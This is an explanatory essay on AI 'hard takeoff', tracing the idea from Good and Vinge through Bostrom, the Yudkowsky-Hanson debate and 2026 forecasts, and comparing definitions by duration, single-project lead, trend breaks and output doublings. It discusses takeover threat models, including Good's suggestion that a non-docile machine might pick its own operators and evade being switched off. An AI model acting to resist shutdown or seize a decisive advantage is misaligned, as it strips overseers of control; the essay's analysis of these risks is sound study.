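# Hard takeoff: what it means, whether speed or irreversibility makes it dangerous, and which routes to plan for

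## What an AI takeoff is and where the idea came from

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the debate, adds that the system must end up capable enough "to control the fate of civilization". A hard (or fast) takeoff is very short, very abrupt, or the work of a single system or project that leaves everyone else behind. A soft (or slow) takeoff is the opposite. These are different properties, and authors who use the term "hard takeoff" often have different ones in mind.

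The usual starting point of a takeoff is human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. The end point is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Neither point is sharply defined, because AI is likely to overtake people in some skills long before others. For that reason Tobias Baumann, whose views appear in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the field's vocabulary, would rather track how quickly autonomous AI systems gain a larger share of the world economy.

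The length of a takeoff came to matter for safety because of how people usually make a technology safe. They build it, watch it fail in small ways, and then change the design, the law or the habits of its users. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that a takeoff lasting decades would let governments react to new developments and let engineers test stronger systems step by step. A takeoff that is over in days leaves only the safeguards that exist on the morning it begins. (The reasoning assumes that people would use the extra decades well, which is far from certain.)

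### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of an AI takeoff is older than the term. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012) found a close precursor in the mathematician John von Neumann's 1949 lectures on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann held that this process degenerates below a critical size but can become "explosive" above it, with each machine producing others more complex than itself. Two years later, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

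The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge (1993) later quoted this passage at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and the process of AI building better AI, which in turn builds better AI, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good was in favor of building the machine, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

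Good's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. If its premises hold, there is a loop in which machines design better machines, but the premises don't determine how fast improvement happens. Each generation might be harder to improve than the last, so the gains could shrink even as the machines kept designing successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who later wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* on this point, treats it as a question about returns on investment (how much growth comes from using thinking to improve thinking) and describes it as an open problem.

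Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1970 he explained why cutting the power might not save them from a machine that wasn't docile. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he suggested that the machine could recommend its own operators, favouring older men with no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, and none of these steps would have to happen quickly.

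Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put a date on the prospect and took a darker view of it. At a NASA symposium in 1993, he forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world fail, and he thought it could come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. The change might take "the blink of an eye" and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. Vinge supported the claim about speed with an analogy. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a comparable gap. He conceded that he had only analogies for what would happen in the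 months after the event.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and thirteen did, according to the introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians email list, which was for people interested in radical technology. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson objected that human progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while the speed of the human brain stayed the same, and that the pace of progress had barely changed in the twentieth century even though computers became enormously faster. He estimated that even if computing power came to dominate the economy, output might double every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total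 thinking power to show an effect. His reply reasonably explains why the evidence would be missing so far, but doesn't show that the effect will come.

The same exchange contains an early use of the terms. Vinge sorted futures, for planning purposes, into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely, followed by no singularity, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of their own software. Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhuman minds, and that his opinions on how soon and how fast were separate matters he was not willing to defend.

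A simple calculation shows why others found the fast version hard to dismiss. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, reposted a letter in which he asks what happens if computing speed doubles every two years and then AIs running on those computers start doing the research. After the first two-year doubling, the next takes one year, the one after it six months, then three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite on paper. Yudkowsky rightly called the speculation half-serious, because it assumes that research speeds up exactly in step with the computers and is never held up by slower experiments, factories or deliveries. Hanson's historical cases are evidence against such a tight link.

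During the 2000s, "hard" and "soft" became the standard labels. In a talk, Vinge (2005) suggested that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be hopeful about a hard one, which he thought would be more like an earthquake than a social change and might be impossible to plan for rationally. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a research group whose central worry was Good's intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk that such an explosion ends in catastrophe. Later in the decade, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued at length about "foom", a nickname for hard takeoff. They disagreed mostly about whether one project would outrun the rest of the world. Hanson did not expect that,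 though he did expect growth that could double the economy within months.

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), drew these threads together in a book. He sorted takeoffs by clock time, from minutes at one end to centuries at the other, and offered a formula for their speed:

growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise during a takeoff and the difficulty probably to fall, so he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, includes a step-by-step reconstruction of the argument whose author did not think it held. The formula is true by definition, as the post points out, so the argument depends on the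 two guesses about whether effort and difficulty will rise or fall.

The book also popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion by the reading group led by Katja Grace (2014), members looked for historical examples. One proposed the American atomic bomb, since the United States might have used its monopoly to dominate the world in the first year after the war. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Grace found it plausible that a whole country could have gained such an advantage from the bomb, but thought any small group inside the project would have struggled to do the same. Even a very large technical lead may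 fall well short of a decisive advantage.

### When, how fast, and whether people can undo it

Good made three separate claims, about arrival, speed and finality. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, expected it to lead to an intelligence explosion, and called it the last invention people need make. He was wrong about the date, which is no evidence either way about speed or finality, but discussions of AI risk still conflate the three claims.

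Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on how the forecaster defines it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly give dates in the 2030s.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a separate dispute from when human-level AI will arrive and how quickly businesses will adopt what the laboratories build. Even if human-level AI arrives late, the takeoff that follows could be fast or slow. The word "slow" is misleading, as the title of *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems are useful along the way and can speed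 up the research, so very powerful AI may come sooner than it would if little happened until a sudden jump.

A change is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or if undoing it would take more than anyone can or will give. This definition applies regardless of how long the change took.

When human-level AI arrives, how fast it becomes superintelligent and whether people can undo the change are separate questions, as two invented scenarios show. In the first, human-level AI arrives in 2030 and takes thirty years to become superintelligent. Each year hospitals, grid operators and ministries hand over more tasks, and the people who used to do them retire. By 2060 there is no way back, because switching the systems off would leave cities without food or power within a week. In the second, human-level AI arrives only in 2090, and one laboratory's system becomes superintelligent over a weekend,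 on an isolated computer with a working cut-off. This takeoff is far faster, but when the test results frighten the staff on Monday morning, they cut the power and wipe the disks, and life outside the laboratory goes on as before.

Good's remarks of 1970 give some reason to doubt that a superintelligence would leave the cut-off alone. If it would not, a fast takeoff would also tend to be irreversible. That claim about how speed affects reversibility needs its own argument.

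Good's loop was hypothetical for most of this history, but in 2026 AI laboratories report that parts of it are happening in their own work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude leads a growing share of the company's AI research. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Both reports are the companies' assessments of their own work. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues want the laboratories to adopt a standard way of tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, which they regard as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability.

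Writers who accept all of this still disagree about whether a takeoff is hard because of how little time it takes, how far one project gets ahead of the rest, a break in the trend, or the lack of time to react. They also disagree about whether the danger comes from speed or from changes that people cannot undo, however slowly they happen. Finally, they disagree about which routes safety planning should cover, since a rapid transition might come from AI that improves AI but might also happen without any self-improvement.

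## Hard takeoff as a matter of elapsed time

On the simplest definition, a hard takeoff is one that takes very little time. This definition requires specifying when the takeoff starts, when it ends and how short it must be, and authors have given quite different answers.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge described a hard takeoff as a transition that takes "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors". A soft takeoff takes years, and people might still argue about when it began and ended. His definition of a hard takeoff requires both speed and lack of warning, but either can occur without the other. A four-day transition could follow ten years of public alarm, and a three-year transition could start without warning. Vinge didn't name either case. He imagined a hard takeoff starting as the side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup (perhaps an accidental one) or at the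 climax of an arms race. The people running an innocent experiment would have no reason to be on guard, which may be why he combined speed and surprise.

In a 2008 interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge said that most of his friends who talked about the singularity thought his figure of about a hundred hours for the transition was terribly unlikely. He defended it with two analogies. One was that early humans learned new ways to hunt far faster than natural selection could have produced a new predator, so they would have seemed impossibly quick to other animals. The other was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet in 2003 and, as he remembered it, reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world in about 20 minutes. Slammer is good evidence that a finished program can copy itself very quickly, but it didn't improve as it spread, so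 it is weak evidence about how quickly a machine could become more intelligent.

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration alone, without the condition about warning. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, his fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, his moderate takeoff months or years, and his slow takeoff decades or centuries. A takeoff of several weeks falls between two bands. He measures from when a system is roughly human-level to when its intelligence is "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". This end point is very demanding, since a system that could outthink any single living scientist, but not all of them working together, would still be in the middle of takeoff.

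### Starting the clock before human level

Tom Davidson moved the starting point in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means the change would pay for itself and organisations could make it within a year if they gave it priority. "Automate" means there are enough computers to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does the work now. An AI that could do a lawyer's job would not count if only a hundred firms could afford to run it.

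Davidson called the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary", but he thought 5% was too low because AI might reach it through one or two isolated successes such as driving, and 50% too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. He started this early because he thought the bigger dispute was about the stretch between AI that is hugely useful but below human level and AI that matches people. His takeoff therefore ends around human level, which is about where Bostrom's begins.

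To estimate its length, Davidson divided a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) it takes to train AI for 100% of tasks than for 20%. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, though he found anything from one factor of ten to eight plausible. If only people did the research, effective compute would grow by about half a factor of ten a year:

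takeoff time ≈ 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years

In a fuller model, where AI takes over part of the research as it improves, this fell to about five years. When Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years. His own estimate was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He expected the next step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to take less than a year.

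The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews earlier forecasts and notes that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. His model put human-level AI in 2040 with his own settings, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. The newer data change the arrival date, but do not show that his estimate of a three-year takeoff was wrong.

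The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replaced Davidson's percentages with a series of milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a project that is trying to build human-level AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Automate all of AI research, with judgment about which experiments to run that matches the best human researcher's |
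| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that getting from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. With his settings, the model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures largely because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. The remaining 40% covers superintelligence coming more than three years after the automated coder,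 or never.

The group has since moved the start of the takeoff closer. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought their dates slightly closer again but made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower. The model now accounts for the fact that a better algorithm doesn't improve an AI until someone uses it to train one, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead was also concerned about delays that simple models leave out, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum takeoff time of six months. He measures that time only up to AI that matches the top human experts, well short of superintelligence. The August forecasts assume that AI progresses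 as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't allow for a government or company choosing to slow it down. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this assumption in its earlier forecasts.

In November 2026 the group published another update. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the move towards earlier dates but disagreed with the group about 2027, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year not far below 50%. The group's model tends to produce earlier arrival dates and shorter takeoffs together, but an earlier arrival date does not by itself imply a shorter takeoff.

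### Years of progress in months

Some people define a fast takeoff as one that compresses years of progress into months. For the model behind *AI 2027*, the forecasters first estimated the "human-only time" between each pair of milestones, which is how long the current human researchers would need to get from one to the other without AI. They then estimated how many times faster AI would make the work. If a step would take people six years and AI makes research twelve times as fast on average, the step takes six months.

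Defining hard takeoff by compression is appealing because "six years of research in six months" describes the upheaval better than "six months" does. The definition still needs a duration, though, because a high rate of compression is alarming only if it lasts. At ten times its normal speed, research produces ten weeks of progress in a week, which most institutions could absorb, but ten years of progress in a year would be much harder to absorb.

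It also depends on a comparison with a world in which people did the work alone, which nobody can observe. Even today's speed-up is hard to measure. Lifland and colleagues cite a study by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, in which AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who find AI useful were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's own staff, the average answer was four times as fast, but the forecasters think employees probably overestimate the effect. Kokotajlo settled on twice as fast. These estimates cover only coding, which is one part of research. Informed people who can't agree whether coding is now 20% or 300% faster will struggle to say whether a given year contained three years of progress or ten.

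Paul Christiano, a researcher who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until this year, expects much faster gains in AI ability within a year or two. His reason, given in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), is that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. His forecast covers the rate of progress but not how long that rate would last.

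### Why the calendar matters

The best argument for measuring a takeoff in clock time is that the institutions meant to control AI need a certain amount of it to act. A legislature usually needs months to pass a law, and a court may need years to decide a case. A new chip factory takes years to build. Some safety tests can't be sped up either. Testers who want to know how a system behaves over eight weeks of ordinary use have to wait eight weeks, however quickly the system thinks. If a takeoff lasts four days, no parliament will pass a law about it before it ends, no matter how much research the machines do in that time.

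The same argument applies to monitoring. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to guide decisions. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, an approach closer to quantitative finance than to ordinary technology forecasting. Anyone planning such a system needs an estimate of takeoff time in weeks or months to decide how often to check the indicators. In an interview reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

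Clock time is also easy to measure, provided that people agree on which day the takeoff began. Two people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree that 90 days have passed. Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth instead, for example by the years between 5% and 30% annual growth. Governments already collect those figures, but he noted that AI could become far more able while bottlenecks held back its effect on the economy. Timing the interval between AI capability milestones avoids this problem, but those milestones are much harder to observe than growth. Davidson acknowledged that it would be hard to measure what share of tasks AI can perform.

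### Eleven months or two

Suppose a company builds an automated coder at the start of January, its systems reach human level at the start of October, and they become superintelligent at the start of December. The takeoff lasts eleven months if we count from the automated coder, as the AI Futures Project does, but two months if we count from human-level AI, as Bostrom does. Two people who both define "hard" as less than six months could therefore disagree about whether a hard takeoff had occurred, even though they agree on the date of every event.

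The two counts differ even more if superintelligence instead comes four days after human-level AI, in early October. This is a fast takeoff by Bostrom's standard and falls within Vinge's hundred hours, but it still comes nine months after the automated coder. Vinge might not call it hard, since an AI that replaces a company's programmers is a fairly obvious precursor.

Real forecasts have the same problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses "takeoff" for the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence and beyond, which leaves out the months or years between the automated coder and that researcher. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, use the word for the full automation of AI research, which is a moment and has no length. In a single set of simulations, Davidson got a median of 2.9 years when he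 counted tasks in the whole economy and 4.3 years when he counted only tasks in software and hardware research. AI may well be able to do much of the research before it can do 20% of the work in the rest of the economy, so the research measure starts earlier.

People outside the company may also start timing a takeoff late. According to dates given by Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic was using its Claude Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026, and the model became public six weeks later, on 7 April. Six weeks is a small error in timing a takeoff that lasts years. But if Mythos Preview had been the human-level system at the start of one of Bostrom's fast takeoffs, the takeoff could have been over before the public knew it had begun.

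Defenders of clock time reasonably reply that every duration needs a start and an end, and that years are a good measure of education even though some people count from nursery school and others from university. "Eleven months from automated coder to superintelligence" and "two months from human-level AI to superintelligence" are both exact, and both are true of the invented timeline. They become ambiguous only when someone shortens them to "a fast takeoff". Zvi makes much the same point about forecasts of arrival dates, where people mean different things and the careful ones say which. Forecasters can also publish a date for each milestone, as the AI Futures Project does, and let readers calculate the intervals.

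Planners can also choose a starting point that suits their purpose. Sarma and colleagues suggest events that should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. A government could measure time from one of these events and ask how long it would then have.

This reply justifies using clock time as a measurement, but clock time alone can't define "hard" because it doesn't establish which interval matters or where to draw the line between short and long. Bostrom drew his lines where he thought the ability of governments and engineers to respond would change. Some critics would rather count the safety work that has to be finished than the days available for it. Both approaches base the label "hard" on what people need to do during the takeoff.

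### What experts have said about its length

The best-known survey on the length of takeoff dates from 2012 and 2013. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited about 550 people to answer a short questionnaire and received 170 responses. They asked people to assume that machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

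The answers varied widely. The means were 19% and 62%, so a minority must have given two years a much higher chance than the median suggests. The group a respondent came from also made a large difference:

| Group | Responses | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
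| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |

People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied more than two-fifths of the responses, and they were by far the most confident that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. The most-cited authors put the chance at no better than even. The 75% figure therefore depends a good deal on who was invited and who replied, and does not reliably represent the view of the field.

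Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts see a low probability of a fast takeoff. By the definition in Bostrom's own book, where a fast takeoff lasts days at most, the respondents were probably even more sceptical than the 10% suggests. The 10% covers any takeoff of up to two years, so a respondent who gave that answer could not consistently assign more than 10% to a takeoff of a few days and might have assigned it almost nothing. The survey's end point is also lower than the book's, because a machine can surpass every individual without surpassing humanity's combined intellect.

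Lifland's December 2025 forecast is much more aggressive, giving a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives less than a year after the automated coder. If human-level AI comes after the automated coder, as he expects, the time from human level to superintelligence must be even shorter. But he is only one forecaster, albeit one who works on this question full-time, and his estimate can't replace a new survey.

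Sarma and colleagues discuss a large, more recent survey of AI researchers from 2023, but the medians they quote from it are for when AI will arrive, so those medians can't update the 10% and 75%. Describing the same milestone differently moved the survey's answers by ten to fifteen years, which is longer than most of the takeoffs that forecasters now discuss.

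## Hard takeoff as one project pulling ahead, or as a break in the trend

Some definitions of hard takeoff don't depend on how long it lasts. When Yudkowsky defended the idea in 2008, he meant that a single AI system would improve until the rest of the world could no longer control it. Writers on the subject call this a local takeoff, as opposed to a global one, in which many systems advance together.

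Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about it late that year on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts as a book. Yudkowsky expected a quick takeoff but wrote that one lasting two years would support his argument equally well. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the takeoff would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. For him, then, the length of a takeoff matters only if it gives outsiders time to catch up or intervene.

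### One system or many

Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Investors would want very good reasons to believe such a plan, and Hanson thought that people who fear a single self-improving AI should offer equally good reasons. His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

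Engelbart's tools helped his team work but didn't change their brains. Yudkowsky thought this was why Engelbart failed to take over the world while the first humans succeeded. An AI that rewrites its own code would be improving the system that makes the improvements, so the Engelbart case is weaker evidence about AI than Hanson suggested.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger if earlier wins make later ones easier or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if rivals can copy each other or need each other's products. One early form of life seems to have eliminated every other, but no single group gained that much from farming or industry. Hanson thought this was mainly because copying had become much easier.

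Yudkowsky expected copying between AIs to be hard. In 2008 nobody bought ready-made knowledge for a new AI program. A chess program could use a database of past games, but it had to do its own learning. He argued that AIs with different designs would store what they learned in different forms, so an improvement one AI made to its own code would be of little use to another. The gains would stay with the system that made them and compound there. Even if AIs could trade improvements, people would be left out, because nobody can install an upgrade in a human brain.

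The part about human brains is as true as it was in 2008, but the part about copying is out of date. Most large language models now share a basic design, the transformer, and developers can train one model on the output of another. A company can still keep its best methods secret, but that depends on its security, not on incompatibility between machines.

Hanson expected a population of machine minds that trade with each other, and he thought computer emulations of human brains would come first. His scenario allowed for rapid change. If the economy doubled every three months, a rate in the range he considered, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. On Yudkowsky's definition this would still be a soft takeoff, because no single project would pull far ahead of the others.

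Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, also expects many systems, in a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he expects specialised systems to do each task better than any single general system could, so one AI is unlikely to do everything first. One service might design chips while another writes software and a third runs tests, and each would help to improve the rest. Drexler puts self-improvement on a scale, from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving itself with almost no outside help. A company whose AI writes most of its code, but which buys its chips and still employs researchers, falls in between.

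Yudkowsky doubted that AI could match people at, say, biology research without general abilities that would suit it to many other jobs. He compared an AI with such narrow abilities to a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Events have supported him on this point, since the leading systems are general models that people use for programming, writing and research. But several rival companies have such models, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

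Yudkowsky also said it would weaken his view to some degree if programmers who only partly understood intelligence smoothly improved an AI to average human ability while it remained unable to redesign itself. He thought this unlikely, but AI has progressed in much this way for most of the years since. He was more confident that the same AI would not then improve smoothly past the smartest humans without ever setting off an intelligence explosion, a prediction nobody has yet been able to test.

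### A jump above the trend

A takeoff might also be hard because progress suddenly departs from its past course. Grace proposed a way to measure such a discontinuity. One first extrapolates past progress on some measure, using judgment about how to draw the line, and then asks how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain:

size of jump in years = size of the gain ÷ past gain per year

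Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 2 points a year for a decade, and a new system raises it by 30 points. The jump equals 15 years of progress at the earlier rate. For a measure that grows exponentially, we count doublings instead. If it has doubled every two years and a new system multiplies it by 32, which is five doublings, the jump equals ten years of progress.

In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett turned this around to define a "continuous takeoff", in which powerful AI arrives roughly as we would expect from past progress. Some readers objected that "gradual" or "incremental" would be a better word, because a continuous curve can be extremely steep. For example, if an ability has doubled every month for five years and does so for another year, it stays exactly on trend and has no discontinuity by Grace's measure, but it grows 4,096-fold in that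 last year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even if there are no discontinuities, and about a 60% chance that it lasts less than five. He measures takeoff from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do 100%. Good evidence that progress will be continuous therefore doesn't show that there will be plenty of time.

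The size of a discontinuity also depends on what one measures and how far back one looks. Barnett notes that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so anyone extrapolating from 1800 would have been badly wrong. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents British economic output over its history as a smooth exponential curve with no visible break at the Industrial Revolution. In the post's invented example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. IQ grows at a steady rate throughout, but anything the public cares about would show a jump.

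Yudkowsky expects a real jump as well as an apparent one. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he predicted a discontinuity when an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. His main historical evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step led to mathematics, guns and spaceships.

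Christiano, who succeeded Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress, replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Large gains in those abilities were available long before evolution happened to produce them. AI companies work on usefulness directly, so they would make any simple change that improved their products tenfold as soon as they found it. He also argues that before anyone builds a remarkable machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one, so there should be AI that is mediocre at improving AI before there is AI that is great at it.

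This is a good answer to the argument from chimpanzees, and it makes a large unused gain less likely, but it doesn't exclude a gain that depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Yudkowsky points to the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, neither of which had a version a year earlier that did most of the job. Christiano points to ships, computers and chess programs, which improved steadily. Both lists are accurate, but neither man has shown which one AI resembles more. Christiano himself gives the fast version about a one in three chance.

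### Doublings of world output

The arguments so far are about what AI can do. Davidson distinguishes this "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff", which is how quickly AI's effects on some part of the world grow.

Christiano proposed a test based on effects in February 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling, takeoff is fast. He added that in a slow takeoff there should likewise be an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. A doubling time of n years corresponds to a steady growth rate of

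annual growth = 2^(1/n) − 1

so the four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year and the one-year doubling needs 100%. The eight-year and two-year doublings need about 9% and 41%. At present, world output doubles roughly every 25 years, which is a little under 3% a year.

Two invented economies show how the test works. Both start with an output of 100.

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
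|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 15% | 127 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 25% | 158 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 30% | 206 | 6% | 117 |
| 5 | 50% | 308 | 10% | 129 |
| 6 | 100% | 617 | 120% | 283 |

On path A, output more than doubles over the first four years, and the first one-year doubling comes two years later, so takeoff is slow. On path B, output grows by only about 25% in the best four years before the final leap, so takeoff is fast. Several years of extraordinary growth would have alerted people on path A, but people on path B would have seen only a year or two of good growth.

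The test measures how steeply growth rises, regardless of how long the rise takes. Suppose the economy grows by 15% a year for twenty years and then doubles in the twenty-first. Output has already risen sixteenfold before that final year, and everyone would have noticed. But at 15% a year output takes almost five years to double, so no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff is fast by Christiano's main criterion.

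A slow takeoff by this standard can also feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a calculation that treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so that world output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces exactly as much as people do:

(1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2

If AI output triples each year, it takes four years to go from 1/81 of human output to matching it. With human output held constant, total output rises over those years from about 1.01 to 2 times human output. That is nearly a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling begins. Even without ordinary growth, though, the economy would grow by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100% in successive years, starting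 when AI was barely 1% of it. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, which would leave no time for a four-year doubling first, and the takeoff would be fast.

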